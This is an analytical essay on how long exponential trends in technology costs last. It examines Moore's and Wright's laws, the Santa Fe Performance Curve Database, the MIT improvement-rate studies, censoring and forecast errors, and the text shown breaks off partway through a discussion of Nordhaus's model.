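# How long exponential trends in technology performance last, and what this implies for AI

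## What is an exponential performance trend, and what does it mean for one to last?

An exponential performance trend is a period in which a technology gets better or cheaper by roughly the same percentage each year. For example, Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimate that the price of a watt of solar capacity fell from about $1,910 in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (in 2013 dollars), a factor of about 2,330. Transistors, hard drives, DNA sequencing and many industrial chemicals have followed the same pattern at very different rates.

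Some of these trends run for decades, so people use them to forecast. They fit a line or curve to past data and extend it into the future, a method called trend extrapolation. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) reviewed 25 studies that used it in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, on subjects from fighter jets and concrete skyscrapers to quantum computers. Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) often apply the same method to computing power or test scores. How far to trust such a forecast depends partly on how long similar trends have lasted. That is hard to establish because people mean different things by "lasted".

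### Metrics, unit cost and the straight line

A performance metric is the quantity used to track a technology's improvement. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, acknowledge that no single metric captures every aspect of performance, since a computer, for example, has a speed, a storage capacity, a size and a price. They use unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost of one fixed unit of a product, such as a watt of solar capacity or one transistor, which allows comparisons between products as different as beer and microchips.

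The weakness of measuring cost per unit is that the unit may not stay the same. A transistor in a modern chip performs quite differently from the separate component that engineers once soldered by hand, and television sets have improved enormously, though each still counts as one unit in the cost series. Electricity is one of the best cases, because a kilowatt-hour is always the same amount of energy. Even there, as Farmer and Lafond note, making power stations cleaner and safer has added to the cost of coal and nuclear power, which appears in a plain cost series as a lack of progress.

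When a price falls by a constant percentage each year, the dollar amount it falls by shrinks. If a product costs $1,000 and gets 10 percent cheaper every year, its price drops by $100 in the first year, $90 in the second and less than $14 in the twentieth. On an ordinary scale, the price curve is steep at first and then flattens. A logarithmic scale gives equal height to equal ratios, so the step from $1,000 to $500 is as tall as the step from $50 to $25. Each 10 percent drop then moves the line down by the same distance, which makes the line straight. People who study such trends nearly always use logarithmic axes because a change in the percentage rate shows up as a bend.

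### Moore's law and Wright's law

Two hypotheses describe how unit cost falls. Moore's law in its generalised form ties cost to the calendar. (The name comes from Gordon Moore of Intel, whose own prediction concerned the number of components on a chip.) In the notation of Farmer and Lafond,

p(t) = p₀ · exp(μt),

where p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change, negative when the product gets cheaper. Taking logarithms gives ln p(t) = ln p₀ + μt, the equation of a straight line with slope μ. For black-and-white television sets they estimate μ at −0.07. At that rate a set that costs $400 today costs about $199 in ten years and $99 in twenty.

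Wright's law ties cost to experience instead. Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer, noticed in 1936 that aeroplanes got cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. The law holds that cost is proportional to cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, raised to a negative power:

cost = B · x^(−w),

where x is cumulative production and B and w are constants for the product in question. Each doubling of x then multiplies cost by the same factor. The formula 1 − 2^(−w), from *Wright meets Markowitz* (2017), converts the exponent into a "learning rate", the percentage fall per doubling. With w = 0.32 the learning rate is 20 percent, and a product that costs $100 when its makers have built 1,000 of them costs $80 at 2,000, $64 at 4,000 and about $51 at 8,000. Ford's Model T is an everyday example: its cost followed Wright's law quite well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired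 Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

For solar panels, Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives a learning rate of 20 percent, an average over several studies. In the data on the same page, capacity grows from 0.3 megawatts in 1976 to 578,553 megawatts in 2019, while the price falls from $106 to $0.38 per watt. That is nearly 21 doublings of capacity, with the price falling about 24 percent per doubling. A footnote on the page gives 19 percent because of an error in the exponent. Learning rates in the literature often differ by this much, depending on the data and the period.

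Wright's law also plots as a straight line, but in the form given in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), both axes are logarithmic and cumulative production replaces time. The law does not fix how long a doubling takes. If production stalls, Wright's law implies that cost stalls too, whereas Moore's law implies that cost keeps falling. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because production has usually grown exponentially as well.

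Both "laws" are hypotheses, and many products fit neither. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without a long-term trend. Our World in Data says that most technologies do not follow Wright's law, and gives bicycles, fridges and coal power plants as examples. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* cautions that such a formula will probably fail when the technology changes substantially.

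### From rates to halving times

A rate such as −0.10 is easier to understand as a halving time, the time the cost takes to fall by half. Setting exp(μt) equal to one half gives t = ln 2/|μ|, or roughly 0.69 divided by the size of the rate. For a metric that rises, such as operations per second, the same formula gives the doubling time. The percentage fall per year is 1 − exp(μ). This is close to |μ| for slow rates but smaller for fast ones, so a μ of −0.50 means a fall of 39 percent a year, not 50.

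The rates and record lengths below come from Farmer and Lafond; the other columns follow by arithmetic.

| Product | μ | Fall per year | Halving time | Years of data | Halvings within the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | 57% | 10 months | 13 | 15 |
| Transistors | −0.50 | 39% | 1.4 years | 38 | 27 |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | 10% | 7 years | 34 | 5 |
| Black-and-white televisions | −0.07 | 7% | 10 years | 22 | 2 |
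| Beer (Japan) | −0.03 | 3% | 23 years | 18 | less than 1 |
| Primary aluminium | −0.02 | 2% | 35 years | 40 | 1 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | 2% | 35 years | 79 | 2 |

The slow rates are sensitive to rounding. A published rate of −0.02 could have been anything from −0.015 to −0.025 before rounding, so the halving time of aluminium could be anywhere from 28 to 46 years. The number of halvings, in the last column, matters more. The transistor and aluminium records are almost equally long in years, but the transistor record covers 27 halvings and the aluminium record barely one. Forty years of steady progress is therefore a much stronger claim about transistors than about aluminium.

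Rates of improvement also change. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) estimate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that solar module costs have fallen 12 percent a year since 1990, which shortens the halving time to between five and six years.

Real series also fluctuate around their trend line. Farmer and Lafond describe each technology by its drift, μ, which is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, and its volatility, which is the typical size of the random departures from that average. For solar modules the volatility is 0.15, larger than the drift. If the departures follow a bell curve, the cost of solar modules should rise in about one year out of four even while the underlying trend is intact. For aluminium the figure is about two years in five, and for transistors one in fifty. A single year of rising costs is therefore weak evidence that a trend has ended,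 except in the fastest-improving technologies.

### Three meanings of "lasted"

Suppose a forecaster says in year 10 that a falling cost "will continue" to fall, and someone checks in year 40. On the strictest reading, the forecast was right only if the cost kept falling at the same rate. On a looser reading, the rate could change, as long as the cost kept falling without a plateau, meaning a stretch of at least about five years with no visible improvement. On the loosest reading, the cost only has to have fallen at all, even if there were long pauses.

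An invented lamp shows how far apart these readings can be. It costs $1,000 in year 0, and the record stops in year 40.

| Years | Change per year | Cost at the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 10 | −20% | $107 |
| 10 to 25 | −5% | $50 |
| 25 to 33 | none | $50 |
| 33 to 40 | −3% | $40 |

If lasting means improving at the same rate, the trend lasted 10 years and ended in a trend break, a sustained change in the rate of improvement. If lasting means continued improvement, it lasted 25 years. If any improvement counts, it lasted at least 40 years. Its full length is unknown because the lamp was still getting cheaper when the record ended.

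The choice affects forecasts. Someone who extended the 20 percent line from year 10 to year 40 would have predicted a lamp for 13 cents. The actual price is 300 times higher, yet the forecaster could truthfully reply that lamps had kept getting cheaper. Averaging doesn't solve the problem, because a line from the first point to the last falls 7.7 percent a year, and the lamp's price did not fall at that rate in any year.

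The strict and loose readings give different answers for onshore wind power. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that turbines have become about 4 percent cheaper each year since 1980, while the remaining investment costs, such as installation and permits, have not fallen on average. If each part made up half of the total today, the total would fall by 2 percent a year. After 17 years, turbines would cost half as much and account for only a third of the total, which would then fall by 1.3 percent a year. The total falls more slowly even though turbines keep improving at the same rate, because the part that does not improve makes up more and more of it. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect the cost of wind electricity to level off towards about $35 per megawatt-hour. They expect no such floor for solar, since module costs and the other investment costs have both fallen by about 12 percent a year.

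Trends also seem to stop and restart fairly often. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the research group AI Impacts, judges that it is not uncommon for a single technology to have periods of both progress and stagnation. For such a technology, the loosest reading of "lasted" can give a lifetime several times longer than the strictest.

### S-curves, hazard rates and censoring

An S-curve describes growth that starts out exponential, then slows and flattens towards a ceiling. In the logistic curve, one of several versions in the studies that Tsai and colleagues reviewed, the growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. A technology still grows at 99 percent of its original rate when it is at 1 percent of the ceiling, at 90 percent of that rate when it is at 10 percent, and at half that rate when it is halfway up. Early data therefore look almost the same whether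 or not a ceiling exists. *Beyond S-curves* (2022) argues that a fit to the beginning of the curve is too uncertain to be of much use, though a forecast would be most valuable then. For a falling cost, the limit is a floor rather than a ceiling. S-curves also describe adoption, which is separate from performance because a market can fill up while the product keeps improving.

The hazard rate is the chance that a trend still running ends within the next year. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that medical researchers use to study the time until death or relapse. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) is a standard introduction. With a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, 60 percent of trends survive ten years and half survive about thirteen and a half. The hazard can also rise with time, as it can for leukaemia patients, or fall, as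 it can after surgery. A long record is a reason for confidence in the next few years if the hazard of trends falls with age, and a warning if it rises.

Censoring means not seeing a trend's true start or end because the data begin late or stop early. It is pervasive in this field. The series in Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) all fall between 1929 and 2013. Many of the chemical series stop around 1970 because their source, a book by the Boston Consulting Group, came out in 1972, so those breaks don't show that the trends ended. As Clark and colleagues explain, censored times understate the true ones, sometimes by a lot. Suppose we observe ten trends for up to 20 years each, and four end after 10 years while six are still running at year 20. The average lifetime of the four that ended is 10 years. Counting the other six as if they had ended at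 year 20 raises the average to 16. The better method divides the four endings by the 160 total years of observation, which gives a hazard of 2.5 percent a year and, if that hazard stays constant, an average lifetime of 40 years.

This works only if the record stops for reasons unrelated to the trend's prospects. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because the drug is making them ill. The equivalent here would be a statistician who stops collecting prices once they have stopped falling. The trend would then wrongly appear to have been continuing when the record ended.

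### What a base rate needs

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a class of comparable cases, such as the share of trends still running after twenty years. Clark and colleagues ask medical researchers to state what event they are counting and when observation starts and ends. Anyone who counts trends should state the same things and describe the population the trends come from.

The population matters because the way it is selected can predetermine how long trends appear to last. A list of famous trends will show that trends last, because they became famous by lasting. Less obvious filters have a similar effect. Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which excluded any product that disappeared after six years. Farmer and Lafond excluded 13 of their 66 technologies because the data did not show statistically significant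 improvement. That is reasonable for testing forecasts of improving technologies, but the remaining technologies can't show how often improvement fails to start.

For solar modules, the start rule changes both the length of the trend and its average rate. Counted from the 1956 price, the trend had run for 57 years by 2013, with prices falling about 13 percent a year on average. Counted from 1980, it had run for 33 years at about 10 percent. The end rule can make an even bigger difference. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues noted that solar costs had recently risen and reported that industry experts expected the rise to be temporary. It was, and costs then fell steeply. The trend would have ended in the 2000s under a rule that ends it at the first sustained rise, but not under one that allows time for the old rate to return.

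## Which technologies are in the databases, and which are missing?

Much of the evidence on long cost trends comes from the Performance Curve Database, which Béla Nagy and his collaborators built at the Santa Fe Institute. They took the data from research articles, government reports, market research and personal communications. The database therefore reflects what other people had chosen to measure and publish, rather than a random sample of technologies.

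### From 62 technologies to 66, 53 and 51

In their 2013 study, Nagy and colleagues included only technologies with at least ten unbroken years of cost (or price) and production data and a functional unit that stayed the same throughout the record. They needed production data because they were comparing forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative output. Sixty-two technologies met these requirements, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Nagy and colleagues warn that the data almost certainly contain significant measurement errors, which they could not quantify.

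Many of the "costs" in the databases are really prices. Farmer and Lafond describe this as true of a few series, but Lafond and colleagues, using nearly the same data, write that cost figures are often unavailable. Prices can be misleading about when a trend ends. A manufacturer can sell below cost to win a market and widen its margin later, so that the price stops falling while the cost of production keeps falling.

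Farmer and Lafond needed only cost data, so they could include DNA sequencing, for which no production data were available, and five series that cover only eight or nine years. They also removed near-duplicates and added a few datasets from elsewhere, which gave them 66 series. They then dropped the 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The table groups the series by sector. Its record lengths cover all 66, but its yearly falls in cost cover only the 53 they kept.

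| Sector | Series | Dropped | Fall in cost per year | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals and metals | 43 | 4 | 1–11% | 8–40 |
| Energy | 10 | 6 | 4–10% | 10–34 |
| Computer and electronic hardware | 4 | 0 | 30–44% | 13–38 |
| Consumer goods | 4 | 1 | 2–8% | 21–22 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | 2–3% | 18–79 |
| Genomics | 1 | 0 | 57% | 13 |

Two thirds of the series are chemicals and metals, and the list has two series each for low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium. Of the 53 improving technologies, 48 got cheaper by 11 percent a year or less. The other five (transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing) got cheaper by 30 percent a year or more. These five are the only precedents in the list for very fast improvement, and two of their records cover only 13 years.

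Most of the records are short. The median length is 16 years, and only eight of the 66 series reach 30. US milk, with 79 years, is by far the longest, but Lafond and colleagues note that the milk series tracks performance instead of cost. No true cost or price series in the list is longer than 40 years.

A few long series therefore supply many of the hindcasts that Farmer and Lafond used to test their method. A hindcast is a forecast made as if from a past date, using only earlier data, and scored against what happened. Each one needed six years of prior data and extended up to 20 years ahead. The record lengths imply that milk supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 hindcasts, about a fifth, and that the six longest series supply more than half. Only nine technologies have enough data to test a forecast 20 years ahead. Farmer and Lafond found that their results stay qualitatively the same when every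 technology gets equal weight.

Lafond and colleagues cut the sample again, to 51, because their study needed production data. They removed DNA sequencing, which had none, and electric cookers, whose output had not grown. They also left out very long series, partly because these would have dominated the forecast errors and partly because computing power was limited. That was sensible for their purpose, but very long series would be the most valuable for studying how long trends last.

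### The 13 technologies that showed no clear improvement

The 13 series that Farmer and Lafond dropped are crude oil, petrol, nuclear electricity, power from combined-cycle gas turbines, onshore gas pipelines, Brazilian ethanol, US corn, refined cane sugar, gas cookers, magnesium, carbon disulfide, hydrofluoric acid and sodium hydrosulfite. Only nuclear electricity and crude oil became more expensive on average, nuclear by about 14 percent a year over its 20-year record. The other eleven became cheaper, some only barely, but not consistently enough to pass the test.

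The test compares the drift with its standard error, which is the volatility divided by the square root of the number of yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond kept a technology if an average fall that large would occur by chance less than 10 percent of the time in a series with no trend. Corn and milk both have an estimated drift of −0.02, but milk passes easily and corn fails, largely because corn's data are noisier. Corn has a volatility of 0.17 over 33 yearly changes, so its standard error is 0.03, larger than the drift. Milk has a volatility of 0.02 over 78 changes, so its standard error is about 0.002. Brazilian ethanol also fails, although its estimated drift of −0.05 is faster than that of many technologies that were kept.

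Whether a series passes also depends on the years it covers. A 40-year series for primary magnesium (made from ore, not scrap) falls by 4 percent a year and passes. The other magnesium series covers 19 years, shows no visible trend, and fails. So some of the 13, such as crude oil, probably had no downward trend to find, but others may have been improving slowly while large price swings hid the trend.

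For estimating base rates, the more serious problem is that the test uses each technology's whole record. The hindcasts are supposed to simulate forecasting without knowledge of later years, but those years helped decide which technologies were in the study. As a result, the test can remove complete reversals while keeping plateaus. Suppose a cost falls by 5 percent a year for ten years, then climbs back to where it started over the next ten. Its average change is zero, so the test removes it, and the study doesn't count the large error a forecaster would have made in year ten by predicting further falls. If the cost had instead stayed flat for the second ten years, the average fall would have been about 2.5 percent a year, and the technology would probably have passed the test.

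Farmer and Lafond checked whether their result depended on which technologies they included. In 10,000 trials they removed about half of the technologies at random, and the growth of forecast errors kept the same shape. The check shows that no small group of improving technologies drives the result. But every sample came from the 53 technologies that had already passed their selection test, so the check can't show how including the 13 that failed would have changed the result.

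In the database, 53 out of 66 series (80 percent) passed the test for improvement, but that share mostly reflects the mix of sectors. Four out of ten energy series passed, compared with 39 out of 43 in chemicals and metals. A database with fewer chemicals and more fuels would have given a much lower overall share.

### Why the length of a record is not the lifetime of a trend

The chemical series that stop around 1970, when the Boston Consulting Group was preparing its 1972 book, are the clearest case of censoring in the database. Oil prices roughly quadrupled in 1973 and 1974, and manufacturers make many of these chemicals from oil or gas, so the records end just before an event that may well have broken some of the trends. The 43 series also amount to far fewer than 43 independent cases, because they cover one industry over much the same decades, and a period of cheap raw materials or growing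 demand would have helped many of them at once.

The recorded length of the solar module trend also depends on the span of data each study used. Nagy and colleagues had 33 years of data, from 1977 to 2009, Farmer and Lafond had 34 years, and Lafond and colleagues had 41.

Records also begin late. Wright's law requires the total number of units ever made, but Lafond and colleagues point out that researchers usually can't see a technology's complete history. They fill the gap by assuming that output had always grown at the rate seen in the data, which makes earlier production equal to the first recorded year's output divided by the growth rate. That is ten times the first year's output if growth is 10 percent a year, and roughly 125 times for milk, where output grew by only about 0.8 percent a year. This correction is workable for a forecasting study, but it gives only a plausible estimate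 of past production and no information about past costs, so the date when a trend began remains unknown.

These series could still contribute to a survival analysis as trends that were running when observation stopped. Examples of trends ending would have to come from other sources or from the longer records.

### What never entered the database

Lafond and colleagues say that the database is not a representative sample. Its compilers took experience curves from the existing literature, and Lafond and colleagues knew of no database with comparable unit costs for all products. A technology therefore got in because someone had thought its cost history worth plotting. This is more likely when the cost has fallen, since researchers had little reason to draw a learning curve for a product whose cost never moved. Still, gas turbines, gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol all got in and then failed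 the test for improvement.

Farmer and Lafond's list has no aircraft, although Wright's study was of aeroplanes. It also lacks batteries, lighting, medicines and software. Some of these would be hard to add under any rules. Anuraag Singh, an engineer who led a later study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told MIT News, in *A comprehensive study of technological change*, that the long-run performance measurements needed for such work have rarely, if ever, existed for software and clinical medicine.

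The data are also old. Our World in Data's public copy of the 66 series has no observations after 2013, and in March 2026 it was still the version retrieved in December 2023. This doesn't show whether the Santa Fe Institute still maintains the original database, but anyone relying on the public copy is missing more than a decade of data, a period in which the price of solar modules fell by more than half.

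### The MIT collections

Christopher Magee and his colleagues at MIT assembled a separate set of trends that does not depend on unit cost. They organised it by "technological domain". *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) defines a domain by its useful purpose and the scientific phenomena it relies on. Sending music over the internet and posting it on CDs serve the same purpose but count as two domains, because one moves information through wires and the other moves physical objects. The measure of performance for both is the amount of music delivered per dollar.

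Benson and Magee report rates from 3.1 to 65 percent a year in the MIT set. These are increases in performance, so they need converting to compare them with falling costs. If a dollar buys 65 percent more each year, the cost of a fixed amount falls by 39 percent, the rate Farmer and Lafond found for transistors. A 3.1 percent increase corresponds to a 3 percent fall. The two collections use different metrics but cover much the same range, apart from hard drives and DNA sequencing at the top and a few very slow products at the bottom. This is reasonable evidence that the wide spread of rates is not peculiar to the Santa Fe data.

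*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) reports a high-quality exponential fit for all 28 of the MIT domains, whereas Nagy and colleagues describe their own fits as ranging from very good to rather poor. A good fit is only weak evidence that a trend never broke. Magee and colleagues consider a fit good if its r², the share of variation that a straight line explains, is above 0.7. A straight line through the logarithms of the invented lamp's yearly prices has an r² of about 0.77, so the lamp's trend would count as a good fit despite its three breaks and eight-year plateau.

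Singh, Giorgio Triulzi and Magee then extended the approach to nearly all patented technology in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020). They sorted 97 percent of US patents into 1,757 domains and calculated how central each domain's patents are, on average, in the network of citations between patents. They then used the relationship between centrality and measured improvement rates in 30 technologies to predict a rate for every domain. The predicted rates range from 1.9 to 228.8 percent a year in the preprint. In the later version that MIT News describes, they range from 2 percent for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216 percent for a group of information-exchange systems. More than 80 percent of the domains improve by less than 25 percent a year.

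This partly corrects the impression left by famous examples, because it suggests that slow improvement is normal. The estimates for the fastest domains deserve less trust because they are the hardest to check. The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15 percent of US patents, and a prediction of 216 percent is far above 65 percent, the highest rate measured earlier. Magee told MIT News that the domains predicted to outpace integrated chips are mainly based on software and algorithms, and Singh says long-run measurements hardly exist for some fields, including software.

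Neither MIT study measures how long a trend lasts. Benson and Magee describe improvement rates as roughly independent of time, and Singh, Triulzi and Magee assign each domain a single constant rate. A single rate would not show whether a domain had improved steadily for 40 years or stalled after 20.

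## Does Wright's law or Moore's law forecast better?

The MIT studies assign each technology one constant rate of improvement, which amounts to forecasting with Moore's law. Under Wright's law, the rate depends on how fast production grows, so the choice of law affects how long to expect a trend to last. Nagy and colleagues used their 62 technologies to compare both laws with four other formulas.

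### Six formulas and one test

In each formula, the logarithm of unit cost is a linear function of one or two other quantities. In the table, t is the year, q is that year's production, and x is cumulative production up to and including that year.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Underlying idea |
|---|---|---|
| Moore | t | Progress comes with time |
| Wright | log x | Makers learn from everything they have produced |
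| Lagged Wright | log (x − q) | The same, but this year's output doesn't count yet |
| Goddard | log q | Producing on a larger scale is cheaper |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | log q and log (x − q) | Scale and learning both matter |
| Nordhaus | t and log x | Time and learning both matter |

Wright's law and Goddard's formula differ most when output falls. If a factory produces half as much as it did the year before, its cumulative production still rises, so Wright's law implies that its costs will keep falling, whereas Goddard's formula implies that they will rise.

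Nagy and colleagues compared the formulas by running hindcasts with each one from many starting years in every technology's record. Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production rather than from the date, so its hindcasts used the actual production from later years.

They scored each hindcast by the difference between the logarithms of the actual and the forecast cost. With logarithms to base 10, a forecast that is ten times too high scores −1 and one that is ten times too low scores 1. They then took the square root of the size of this error, because in that form the errors grew roughly in a straight line with the forecast horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the date it was about:

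√|log(actual) − log(forecast)| ≈ α + β · horizon.

Nagy and colleagues estimated α and β from 37,745 errors. Across the formulas, α was between 0.16 and 0.19 and β between 0.024 and 0.028. They describe this as growth of about 2.5 percent a year, but that figure refers to the transformed error. Squaring the transformed error and raising 10 to that power converts it to an ordinary error. With α at 0.175 and β at 0.025, a typical forecast is off by about 10 percent after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty.

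### How the formulas ranked

Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's formula before the final comparison. It fitted past data well, but its forecasts for later years had large, erratic errors, which are a typical sign of overfitting. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so it is impossible to tell from the data how much of the fall in cost is due to each. For example, if cumulative production grows at a rate of 0.20 a year and cost falls at 0.10, Moore's law and Wright's law with an exponent of −0.5 both fit perfectly. So does an absurd mixture of the two, in which an exponent of −1.0 is combined with a tendency for costs to rise by 0.10 a year. If production growth then slows to 0.15, the three versions imply cost declines of 0.10, 0.075 and 0.05 a year, respectively. Small fluctuations in the data can determine which version fits best.

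Of the five remaining formulas, Wright's law did best overall, with Moore's law close behind. The errors of Moore's law grew faster than those of Wright's law, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Errors from the Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen formula also grew faster, probably because its extra coefficient made it prone to overfitting too. Goddard's formula was clearly worse at short horizons but did almost as well as the others at longer ones, which Nagy and colleagues take as a sign that economies of scale account for much of the predictability.

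Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas. For forecasts ten years ahead, the published ranges for the formulas imply typical errors of a factor of 1.4 to 1.7. Forecasts for a technology at the favourable end of both technology ranges would typically be off by 5 percent, and those for one at the unfavourable end of both by a factor of 3.6. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast.

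Using either law may matter more than choosing between them. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared experts' cost forecasts for energy technologies with forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. The laws' forecasts were closer to the actual costs in 2019 than the experts' were, but both sets of forecasts underestimated progress in almost every technology.

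### Why the two laws are hard to tell apart

The economist Devendra Sahal explained in 1979 why such different ideas can give the same forecasts. Moore's law gives the cost as p = p₀ · exp(μt). If cumulative production also grows exponentially, at a rate r, then x = x₀ · exp(rt), which means that t = ln(x/x₀)/r. Putting this value of t into Moore's law gives

p = p₀ · (x/x₀)^(μ/r).

This is Wright's law with an exponent of μ/r. Any product with steady exponential trends in both cost and cumulative production follows both laws, so more data of the same kind will not distinguish between them.

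Lafond and colleagues estimated all three numbers separately for 51 technologies, so we can check whether the identity holds. The table shows seven of these technologies.

| Product | μ | r | μ/r | Exponent as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | −0.121 | 0.318 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Transistors | −0.498 | 0.582 | −0.86 | −0.85 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | −0.446 | 0.634 | −0.70 | −0.68 |
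| Primary aluminium | −0.022 | 0.092 | −0.24 | −0.21 |
| Polystyrene | −0.061 | 0.214 | −0.29 | −0.16 |
| Wind turbines | −0.038 | 0.357 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| Milk | −0.020 | 0.007 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

The match is close for solar modules and transistors, but looser for polystyrene and wind turbines, whose cumulative production grew much less evenly. Even a large exponent may reveal little about learning. Milk's exponent of −2.6 implies a very high learning rate, with costs falling by 83 percent each time cumulative production doubles. But at a growth rate of 0.007 a year, a doubling takes 99 years. The exponent is large because production hardly grew, and the 2 percent yearly improvement may have had little to do with that growth.

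Production does not grow perfectly exponentially, but its ups and downs give little help in telling which law is right, because most of them disappear in cumulative production, the total of everything made so far. If output has long grown by 10 percent a year, a normal year adds about 10 percent to that total, and a year in which output halves still adds about 5 percent. Lafond and colleagues derive an approximate formula in which the volatility of cumulative production equals the volatility of output times √tanh(g/2), where g is the growth rate of output and tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. At 10 percent growth, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as output. In their data the smoothing is often even stronger. For benzene, the volatility is 0.114 for output and only 0.012 for cumulative production, so cumulative production plotted over time on a logarithmic scale looks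 much like a straight line.

### Wright's small advantage

Lafond and colleagues also compared the two laws' forecasts, but used a different method. They related each year's change in cost to that year's change in cumulative production, and started each forecast from the latest known cost. Nagy and colleagues had started from a fitted trend line, which can lie well above or below the latest cost. Lafond and colleagues based each forecast on six years of data and forecast up to 20 years ahead. They also divided the errors by each technology's volatility, because otherwise the large errors for hard drives would have outweighed the small ones for sodium.

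In the vast majority of cases, the two laws' errors had the same sign and a similar size. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. This overstates its practical advantage, because Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production. Someone using Wright's law in 1990 to forecast solar prices for 2000 would have had to forecast how many panels manufacturers would make by then, and any error in that forecast would have carried over into the price forecast. With Moore's law, they would have needed only the number of years.

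Knowing production helps most when production has been erratic. Output of titanium sponge, the raw form of the metal, fluctuated widely, and yearly departures from Wright's law are 0.075, compared with 0.099 from Moore's law. For solar modules the figures are 0.145 and 0.153, so production data add little. For hard drives Wright's law fits worse, at 0.364 compared with 0.314 for Moore's law.

*Forecasting technology costs via the experience curve* (Alberth, 2008) reaches a very different conclusion, that forecasts based on cumulative capacity are "vastly superior" to those based on time. A working-paper version, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007), describes the procedure for Wright's law. For each of 12 technologies, Alberth started with two data points and forecast the price one to six doublings of cumulative production ahead, then added one data point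 at a time and forecast again. This produced up to 130 forecasts at a distance of one doubling, but only four technologies had enough data for six. A doubling typically took two to six years.

Alberth's errors for Wright's law centred on zero when measured in logarithms, but such forecasts can still be too low on average in money. For example, if the actual price is as likely to be double the forecast as half of it, the average price is 25 percent above the forecast. When the forecasts were based on more experience, the average error moved closer to zero, but the spread of the errors grew by about half.

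Alberth chose technologies that were still growing and acknowledged that all of them had achieved some success. Lafond and colleagues compared the laws on 51 technologies, and their result was much closer to that of Nagy and colleagues than to Alberth's. These two larger comparisons deserve more weight than Alberth's, which covered only a small group of growing technologies, and they show at most a slight advantage for Wright's law.

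### What happens when production growth changes

The two laws give different forecasts as soon as production stops growing at its past rate. Lafond and colleagues found that cumulative production of solar modules grew at a rate of 0.318 a year. If that rate dropped to 0.10, Wright's law would imply a cost decline of 0.38 × 0.10 = 0.038, or just under 4 percent a year. Moore's law would still imply 0.121, or about 11 percent a year. After ten years, a module that costs $100 today would cost $68 under Wright's law and $30 under Moore's.

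No product's output can grow exponentially forever, so this situation will eventually arise for every technology that lasts long enough. Consider a product whose output has grown by 10 percent a year for a long time and whose cost falls by 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production. Cumulative production has been doubling about every seven years, but if output levels off, the next three doublings take 10, 20 and 40 years. A cost of $100 then falls to $80 after 10 years, $64 after 30 and $51 after 70. Extending the old yearly rate would have given a forecast of $12 after 70 years. On a chart of cost against time, the trend appears to break, although Wright's law has held throughout.

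Nagy and colleagues recognised that only products whose production did not grow exponentially could be used to tell which law forecasts better, and that their database had too few of them. They suspected that Moore's law would do significantly worse over longer periods, partly because other research had found that information technologies improved faster than exponentially over long spans.

The record for space launches is longer and less regular. *From Sputnik to Starship* (Terzi and Nicoli, 2026) uses data on 4,405 launches between 1960 and 2025. Over that period, the average cost of sending a kilogram to orbit fell from $87,023 to $3,868. Wright's law explains 79 percent of the variation in yearly average cost, and Moore's law explains 74 percent. These figures measure how well each law fits the whole record in hindsight, which is an easier test than forecasting.

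Neither law would have predicted the plateau in the middle of that record. Costs fell quickly during the race to the Moon, then rose slightly and stayed roughly level from the early 1970s to the early 1990s. Rockets kept carrying payloads throughout, so Wright's law implied that costs would keep falling. Terzi and Nicoli estimate that costs fell by 17 percent per doubling of cumulative payload during the Cold War and by 44 percent afterwards. A forecaster who used the Cold War rate in 1990 would have greatly underestimated how fast costs would fall, even if they had known about every future launch.

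### Does making more of a product make it cheaper?

Governments often justify subsidies for a new technology by arguing that more production will lower its cost. Wright's law supports this argument only if production causes the cost to fall. But cheaper products also sell better, so falling costs can cause production to rise. Costs can also fall for reasons unrelated to a product's own output, such as advances in other industries, while its sales grow.

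The economist William Nordhaus built a simple model to show how these effects become mixed up. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, work through it in detail. Costs fall at a rate a regardless of production, and by a further b for each unit increase in the logarithm of cumulative production. Demand grows at a rate d by itself, and each 1 percent fall in price raises it by a further ε percent. If production and cumulative production grow at the same steady rate, someone who relates cost to cumulative production alone will measure an exponent of

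−(a + b·d)/(ε·a + d).

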